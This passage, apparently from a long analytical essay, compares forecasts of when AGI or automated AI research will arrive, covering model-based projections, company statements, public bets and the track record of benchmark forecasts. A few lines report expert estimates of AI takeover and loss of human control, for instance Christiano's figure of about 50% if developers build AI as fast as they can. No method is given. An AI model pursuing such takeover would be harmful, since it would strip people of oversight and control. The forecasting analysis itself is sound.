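The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulations with different inputs. The group kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In these runs, the AI usually has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and SAR follows within months. When the group also required a factor of only 1.2 in May, SAR arrived later, because such runs tend to have slower growth.

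Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The filtered forecast therefore comes from runs the group had recently considered very unlikely. If the model is missing something important, selecting its most extreme runs won't fix that. The group acknowledges that the model was wrong and has proposed several explanations, but it had not settled on one when it published. The December 2025 revision now looks worse, because it had moved the dates back mainly by assuming a smaller speedup before full automation.

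To reach even odds, a forecaster who fully trusted the 4% would need evidence 24 times as likely to appear if the speedup is that large as if it isn't (0.04 × 24 = 0.96). METR's estimate is hardly that strong, because METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of that gain, its contribution is 1.24-fold, barely above the 1.2 that the group assumes for May. The group could reasonably update faster than this forecaster because it had never fully trusted its model.

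The update depends less on METR's report than its timing suggests, but it depends almost entirely on one company. Without the report, the employees' estimates and Anthropic's automation ratings still give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's August median and much earlier than Lifland's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Anthropic had also published an estimate of at least 1.5-fold with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's report changes the forecast from "around the end of 2027" to "probably in 2027", and it is the only one of these sources that outsiders produced.

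Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important part, how much of the acceleration is due to AI. The redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence strengthens the case. The evidence may do so, but a forecaster who relies on it is trusting METR's judgment. OpenAI later found only a small increase in its own pace, which is a reason for more doubt but doesn't refute the forecast, since the forecast requires only one company to reach SAR.

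Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Modest doubts about the evidence are enough to produce that difference. Suppose a reader thinks METR has a 60% chance of being right about AI's contribution, and gives SAR a 65% chance of arriving in 2027 if METR is right and a 20% chance if METR is wrong. Her forecast is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 20% = 47%.

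## Dated predictions by companies, official reports and individuals

The AI Futures Project publishes the models behind its dates, so readers can see which assumptions affect them. Company leaders and public figures more often give a date in an interview or a blog post, with a loosely defined milestone and no probability. Someone has to make such a prediction more precise before anyone can check it.

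### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and independently complete tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

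Anthropic did not give a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that the company's blog post used "we expect", while its formal submission to the government used "could emerge as soon as". Amodei wrote in his essay that powerful AI might take much longer. Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%.

Redwood then listed what a system matching Amodei's description should be able to do:

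- automate AI research and development almost completely
- do nearly all the remote work of a typical company or lab in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

In late 2025, Redwood gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of being right. Redwood will consider the prediction false if, at the start of July 2027, AI is clearly not capable of any of what Anthropic predicted.

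A test in July 2027 would come too late to serve as a warning, so Redwood also derived earlier milestones. It assumed that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027 and that progress would be fairly smooth, then compressed the AI 2027 scenario to fit. Anthropic never endorsed these milestones.

| Date | Speed of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day of work |
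| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Research engineering almost fully automated | Almost all |

Redwood itself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. Progress has been faster than that but is far behind the September row. Redwood suggested halving a model's METR horizon to estimate its horizon on a company's own engineering tasks. This reduces the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra from a work week to 20 hours, or two and a half working days. If "many months" means four, the milestone requires a horizon about 33 times as long as AI had in September. Closing that gap would take five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate.

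Anthropic's employees report larger speedups than the table requires, but METR considers their estimates very weak evidence. Anthropic's prediction is therefore still unresolved in December 2026, and will probably turn out to be wrong unless progress speeds up enormously within months.

Redwood extended METR's trend to forecast a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by May. In August, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt still thought full automation of AI research might come in 2030 or 2031, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026).

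Amodei has mostly stood by his view. In February 2026, he expected the "geniuses" within a few years, possibly that year, and gave them a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. In March 2025, he had also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He now says that this happened at Anthropic but not across the industry, and Mowshowitz considers the prediction clearly wrong.

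### OpenAI's two goals and Google's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki described these as internal goals and warned that the company "absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates. A company can sensibly aim for something it has only a 30% chance of achieving, so a goal is not necessarily a forecast.

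In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built the intern. The company defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in OpenAI's data for October, its agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks that take people four to eight hours. Both claims can be true if researchers give the system suitable tasks and correct its mistakes, but then the goal required much less reliability than a manager would expect of a human intern.

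Researchers at OpenAI evidently find the agents useful. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites company data showing that use by the heaviest-using tenth of researchers rose from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure demand and don't show how much research the agents completed.

The automated researcher should be able to carry out larger research projects by itself. OpenAI's target for it is March 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier, in 2027, although that milestone is probably harder to reach.

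Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has given longer estimates. In 2025, he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, and in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including scientific creativity. He made these estimates before the autumn's results in mathematics.

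Other Google leaders have since talked about AI improving itself, but have not given a date for AGI. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as speaking in October of "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors to expect AI to speed up Google's model development further over the next twelve months, but he gave no figure, so nobody outside Google can check the prediction.

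### An official range without probabilities

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official consensus. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired its second edition, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. In its outlook for 2030, AI progress could slow down or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

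Adding probabilities would require agreement that does not exist. If half of a panel gives dramatic acceleration a 5% chance and the other half gives it 60%, the average of 32.5% matches nobody's view and hides the disagreement that a government most needs to know about. The report is also meant to summarize evidence for governments with different policies, and a single number could look like an argument for one of those policies. Without probabilities, however, no outcome in 2030 could show the report to be wrong. A minister can learn from it to prepare for several futures, but not how much to spend on each.

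### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In a 2023 interview, he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy. He put the chance at 40% by 2040, according to Chartable's *Paul Christiano*.

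In November 2026, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow down, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of losing control of AI in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He said two things had greatly changed his views in the previous two months: AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and the evidence from METR and Anthropic. He also said AI had moved much faster than he anticipated.

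In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He stressed that such numbers are personal opinion and aren't based on a model or on comparable past events. The one-year forecast will be easy to check in November 2027 if nobody slows development, but a single result will be weak evidence of his forecasting skill.

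Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote on November 13 that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible.

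Patel's change of mind began before the METR report he cites. By mid-October, he was telling the economist Tyler Cowen that AI would match people across all cognitive domains in a couple of years, according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). He also described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months (by about July 2027) but would not say why.

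Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve high school competition problems, and two years later it was producing results that experts had sought for decades, through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks those strengths matter even more in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter and can measure both, whereas mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true.

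One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that finding a measure worth optimizing is most of the work, and that good training data is hard to get. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers already have useful measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. However, the study used public datasets, and Wu's point is strongest for work such as running a company, where it can take years to measure whether a decision was right.

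Patel concedes today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. His forecast depends on automated research closing those gaps within about a year.

### Slower progress or another route

Toby Ord doubts that success at proofs carries over so easily. Patel quotes him as seeing "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer if AI research consists mostly of well-defined problems, but METR found AI-designed evaluations useless, which suggests that some of the problems are not well defined. Ord has also argued that gains from reinforcement learning require very large increases in computing power, so the rapid progress since 2024 may be hard to sustain. He has made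 no dated prediction that has come due.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of what company researchers report. He expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, which will make experiments far easier, but he does not think this will make the models themselves dramatically different in nature. Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he estimates that AI's feedback on its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

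Others doubt that large language models are the right starting point. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found his own company, thinks AI must learn how the physical world works, mainly from video and other sensory data, and plan with that knowledge. In January 2025, he predicted that within five years, or by January 2030, nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. In 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

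Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He cited agents' poor memory, their inability to keep learning on the job, and the time it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a reliable product. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that two months later, new coding agents astonished Karpathy, who wrote that they were transforming his profession. He had changed his mind about programming, but he did not give a new date for AGI.

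Gary Marcus argues that language models are unreliable because they lack explicit models of the world, and that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He has been more willing than most skeptics to name dates. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029. When Musk later predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet, and an investor raised the stake, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not accept, and his prediction for 2025 did not come true, as Marcus had expected.

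Skeptics also disagree about how far away AGI is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but for 2027 he predicts robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games.

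AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) gives less weight to the date of a laboratory breakthrough. Its author, a Princeton computer scientist, takes AI self-improvement seriously but argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The bet on ten tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a public bet on December 30, 2024. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

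1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
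7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human help. Ten separate systems would not count, though developers may tailor a system to a task at modest cost. A panel of judges will decide and may take months.

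If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should bet only if he is at least 91% confident of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both have pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the winner gains only the right to choose the charities. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

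No judge has ruled on the bet yet. AI has come furthest on the tenth task. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have produced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Anthropic then shortened from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The bet instead requires success on all 20 papers in a set from different fields.

The same newsletter still describes AI as remarkably bad at writing. If AI fails at the book and the screenplay, it must succeed at all of the other eight tasks. Even if it had an independent 90% chance at each, its chance of passing all eight would be only 43%. Marcus therefore seems more likely to win, although AI has made far more progress in mathematics than most people expected when the bet began. He could win even if AI makes historic scientific discoveries, because AI must also write great screenplays or great books.

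### Who gains from an early or late date

AI companies have an incentive to predict early dates, which can attract investors, customers and staff. 80,000 Hours also points to a selection effect, since people who think AGI is near are more likely to start or join an AI company. It notes that company leaders see unreleased models first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, despite being too optimistic.

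Skeptics have interests too. LeCun's company needs investors who believe that language models are a dead end, and Marcus has written books and a newsletter on the failures of AI. Patel's podcast benefits from dramatic forecasts. A well-known forecaster also loses some reputation by changing their mind in public, which could keep people on either side from revising their forecasts soon enough. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, thinks many of November's updates were overdue because the companies had been reporting similar things for months.

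There is much less evidence that these interests change the numbers. Anthropic used its most confident wording in a blog post rather than in its formal submission, as one would expect if publicity mattered. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August, and four had failed. All four were too early, including Amodei's on code, Musk's on superhuman AI and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about company forecasts in general.

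Other evidence suggests that company leaders mostly believe what they say. The Anthropic employee whom Patel quoted gave an early date in private conversation. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has also published a second essay calling for legislation and for slowing frontier AI development. Those proposals seem unlikely to attract investors, though an established company can benefit from rules that burden its rivals. On the other hand, Mowshowitz observed in February that Anthropic was investing more cautiously than Amodei's dates implied. Amodei explained that a company growing tenfold a year can go bankrupt if it buys computing power slightly too early. That view is compatible with expecting AGI soon, but it shows that he was unwilling to risk the company's survival on the exact year.

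Larger bets give some indication of what people believe when an error costs them money. In August 2026, a group including the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and an ally. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who gives such growth more than a 20% chance, so his group could think it unlikely and still be right to bet.

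People without a product to sell have also made large errors, usually by expecting slower progress than occurred. Redwood Research, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts all underestimated recent progress on reasoning or software tasks. Financial interest may explain why company leaders predict earlier dates than other people do, but it can't explain why so many outsiders predicted dates that were too late.

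## How the sources compare in definitions, shared data and accuracy

These are the latest central dates from the main forecasts, ordered roughly from the easiest milestone to the hardest. The order is a matter of judgment, because no single scale of difficulty covers both a test that needs a robot and a test of research skill.

| Milestone | Source and method | Central date | Condition | What people can score already |
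|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (four tests) | Metaculus, crowd forecast | September 2027 | None | Some of the tests |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, company goal | March 2028 | None | The earlier "research intern" goal |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project, models and judgment | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | Time horizons, revenue |
| General AI (four harder tests, one with a robot) | Metaculus, crowd forecast | November 2030 | None | Average MMLU score |
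| AI with all human cognitive abilities | Demis Hassabis, personal judgment | End of the decade | None | Nothing |
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic, company statement | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | Redwood Research's interim milestones |
| AGI (beats 90th-percentile professionals) | Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Benchmarks, time horizons |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project, models and judgment | About the end of 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | Time horizons, revenue |
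| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | AI Impacts, survey | 2042 | No major disruption to science | Narrower tasks |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | AI Impacts, survey | 2098 | None | Narrower tasks |

The table omits Cotra's estimate of 2040 for transformative AI, which she chose before ChatGPT came out. It also omits prediction markets, where traders bet on what OpenAI will announce.

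### What remains when the milestones match

The forecast dates span about 70 years, and question wording alone can produce most of that spread. AI Impacts asked about "every task" and "every occupation" in the same survey and got dates 56 years apart.

TED-AI, Hassabis's AGI and the AGI forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are similar enough to compare, because all three concern cognitive work and none requires a robot. The forecast dates are about the end of 2027 for TED-AI, the end of the decade for Hassabis's AGI and 2050 for the panel's AGI. The panel's date is conditional, and without the condition it becomes roughly 2057, so the earliest and latest dates still differ by about 30 years.

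Most of that 30-year gap is probably a real disagreement about AI, since definitions can't explain it. TED-AI has the earlier date even though it demands more ability. It has to match top experts, while the panel's AGI has to beat only the 90th-percentile professional. The panel's other requirements, on price, public sale and agreement among panelists, could add a few years. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's news, but Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was already 2030 early in the year, which still leaves a gap of 27 years. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and dropping that assumption would narrow the gap somewhat.

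Smaller gaps between surveys mean much less. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and has to cost less than human labor, so it should come well after AGI as the panel defines it, but AI Impacts' date for it is eight years earlier than the panel's date for AGI. In 2023, AI Impacts also got answers 17 years apart just by asking for probabilities instead of dates. A ten-year difference between two surveys could therefore come entirely from how they ask the question.

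People may mean different events by the same milestone. Zvi lists several things people mean by "timelines", including the time until a certain system exists, until humans drop out of AI research, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. In November, Lifland wrote that he feared humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

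### One dataset behind several forecasts

Much of the evidence for early dates comes from a few measurements:

| Measurement | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | The AI Futures Project's model, Cotra's and Redwood Research's predictions for 2026, a question to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Anthropic's AECI, the AI Futures Project's revenue method, Naam's estimates of benchmark horizons |
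| METR's assessment of Anthropic | The AI Futures Project's November forecasts, Christiano's and Patel's revised views |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam observes that several famous charts showing a coming takeoff use METR's data or its way of measuring tasks. His critique also depends on the trackers.

The longest chain of sources that depend on one another starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's AECI adapts it, METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration relies on the AECI, and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts rely on METR. An error in the AECI would affect both METR's estimate and the forecasts.

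METR's figure depends on how analysts handle the benchmark data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, an acceleration of 1.4 implies a speedup from AI of only 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.32. If the lower figure is right, everyone who relied on the higher one would have to revise their estimates.

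Readers can easily count shared evidence more than once. A reader might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4. New data that are three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't should raise her odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Three forecasters then use the data to argue for early dates. If she treats their forecasts as three separate discoveries, she triples her original odds three times and reaches 27 to 4, or 87%, even though the data still justify only 43%.

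Three forecasters are still somewhat better than one, because they may make different mistakes in interpreting the data. Say that flaws in the data typically shift every forecast by four years in the same direction, and that each forecaster's own mistakes typically add an unrelated error of two years:

- one forecast: √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 years of error
- the average of three forecasts from the same data: √(4² + 2² ÷ 3) ≈ 4.2 years
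- the average of three forecasts from independent data: 4.5 ÷ √3 ≈ 2.6 years

Adding more forecasters who use the same data can never bring the error below four years.

Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. FutureSearch followed a group of well-known forecasters and found that most moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Many, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community, then moved them later. Everyone in the group who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Sensible people responding to the same news would behave like this, so the pattern doesn't show that they copy each other. But if they are responding to the same news, counting how many changed their dates adds little information beyond the news itself.

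The same caution applies to November. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's report changed the minds of experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. The AI safety researchers among them belong to what Mother Jones calls a small world. Christiano, for example, is married to Cotra, who works at METR. But Christiano and Patel also cited AI's results in mathematics, which are separate evidence.

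### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a forecasting contest with $30,000 in prizes. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June 2022, including MATH and MMLU. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later also used these two benchmarks.

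| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters didn't expect AI to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that pace surprisingly fast, but progress was faster still. Google published the record-setting result on the last day that counted, so the forecast would have been much closer if the deadline had been slightly earlier. On another question, about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate tampering, progress was a little slower than the forecasters expected.

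The 421 one-year forecasts that Epoch AI scored came from a broader survey, which AI Digest, a website about AI trends, ran at the start of 2025. Besides FrontierMath and company revenue, it covered these questions:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
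| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those in Steinhardt's contest, and one was too high. But AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of its respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The improvement may be due more to who took part than to a general gain in forecasting skill.

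The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents considered the test very hard and didn't extend the past trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny, so their forecasts partly reflected what they expected companies to publish.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Forecasters doubted that a model could give real help to a beginner trying to make such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time.

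The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey that covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Final scores won't be available until 2026 ends.

### Forecasts of money, jobs and public opinion

Some forecasts of AI's effects on the world were too low, as were forecasts of its benchmark scores, which is what we would expect if forecasters simply underestimated AI. Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

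Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. The same people expected public concern to rise far more than it did. AI Forecast Ledger has settled five predictions, and only one was correct: that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is close to a benchmark. Three of the four wrong predictions were about work. They were Amodei's prediction about code, Altman's about AI agents, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

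The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has a similar mix. It counted as correct a prediction that a Chinese lab would lead a major leaderboard, although the lab, the maker of Kimi K3, led only a web development ranking. It gave partial credit to a prediction that opposition to data centers would sway American elections, because the issue had entered campaigns but the November results were not yet known. Forecasts about robots have mostly been too early as well. The expert predictions in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* include a machine that can physically assemble any Lego set by 2026, but apparently no such machine exists yet.

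Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become impressive at the rate people with short AGI timelines predict, but useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. The remark fits jobs fairly well, but it doesn't fit revenue. Revenue can grow as soon as customers find a product worth paying for, while replacing radiologists also requires hospitals to reorganize their work, regulators to approve it and someone to accept liability.

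Forecasters have underestimated AI test scores in the past. For AGI forecasts, this is a reason to predict an earlier date for automated AI research, much of which happens on computers. It is a much weaker reason to predict an earlier date for full automation of labor, where forecasters have often expected change too soon.

### From next year to the next decade

In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s, and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Forecasters in different decades kept predicting about the same wait, which suggests they relied more on habit than on evidence.

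Forecasts from two of the surveys still fall in that range. AI Impacts' most recent date for high-level machine intelligence was 18 years after the survey, and the panel's conditional date for AGI was 24 years ahead. This doesn't mean either is wrong, and the wait forecast by AI Impacts' respondents has shortened from 45 years in 2016.

The study's second finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, is often cited but was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their own spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, including whether it relied on expert authority, but they had taken it to show whether the person was an expert.

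It is reasonable to judge long-range forecasters by their short-range record when the date they predict depends directly on a quantity that people can already measure, as Cotra's did on the growth of effective compute. A forecaster who keeps getting such quantities wrong will also get the date wrong, unless the errors cancel out. Skills such as noticing trends and revising forecasts promptly should also help over any period.

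Most of the direct evidence does not link accuracy on short-range questions to a particular view of the long term. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy had no significant link to their views of long-term risk. AI Digest's respondents who gave early AGI dates were about as accurate as those who gave later ones. Short-range questions also don't cover the main point in dispute, which is whether AI research will start to sustain its own acceleration.

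One year's results are a small sample. The benchmark questions in AI Digest's survey all depended on the same few new models, so a forecaster who guessed right about those models would do well on most of them. Cotra came third in that survey, but she soon wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her next forecasts, for 2026, looked too low.

AI forecasters might eventually provide a better test. The Hindustan Times explains that developers can give a bot only the information available at some past date, have it predict what happened next, and then rerun it with changes. In principle, they could ask a bot in 2026 to forecast 2025 from what people knew in 2015, and score the forecast immediately. But today's language models were trained on text about the years in between, so a correct answer might come from that text rather than from forecasting.

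### How 80,000 Hours weighs the experts

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has published one of the few attempts to weigh groups of forecasters against each other. It compares the dates by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving.

| Group | Forecast made | 25% chance by | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2025 | 2026 | See the next models first | Incentive to exaggerate |
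| Metaculus forecasters | 2025 | 2027 | Short-range forecasting | Unusual interest in AI |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | Excellent record, know AI | Unusual interest in AI |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Understand the technology | Inconsistent answers |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Short-range forecasting | Know less about AI |

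The author gives some weight to every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect it much later. The review doesn't put numbers on the weights, although they make a large difference. A simple average of the five dates is 2032. Leaving out the survey of 33 tournament superforecasters, who answered before ChatGPT came out, moves the average almost four years earlier, to between 2028 and 2029.

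Several of the review's dates are outdated. In February 2026, its text already gave 2029 for Metaculus, while its table still gave 2027. The review uses AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which a newer one has since replaced, and leaves out the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The figure for company leaders, "25% by 2026", is the weakest because it is an interpretation of loose remarks. Leaders mostly talked about AGI in two to five years, without clearly defining it.

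The groups also overlap, which equal weights would ignore. 80,000 Hours says that Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety both attract people with an unusual interest in AI, and Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, co-wrote *AI 2027*. Counting them as separate groups gives extra weight to the views of similar people. 80,000 Hours also treats success at short-range forecasting as a strength of three of the groups, but warns that it may not carry over to distant and unfamiliar events. The results from the tournament and from AI Digest support that warning more strongly than they support treating short-range success as a strength.

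None of this overturns the review's conclusion, which is modest enough to hold even if the weights change a lot. The review also argues by analogy that if 30% of experts say your airplane will explode and 70% say it won't, you shouldn't ignore the danger just because they disagree. That is a sound argument for preparing early, but it is so strong for airplanes because a passenger can easily take another flight. Preparing for AGI by 2030 can mean giving up a career or delaying a useful technology, so the decision depends more on whether the true chance is 5% or 50%, and a list of disagreeing experts can't establish that.
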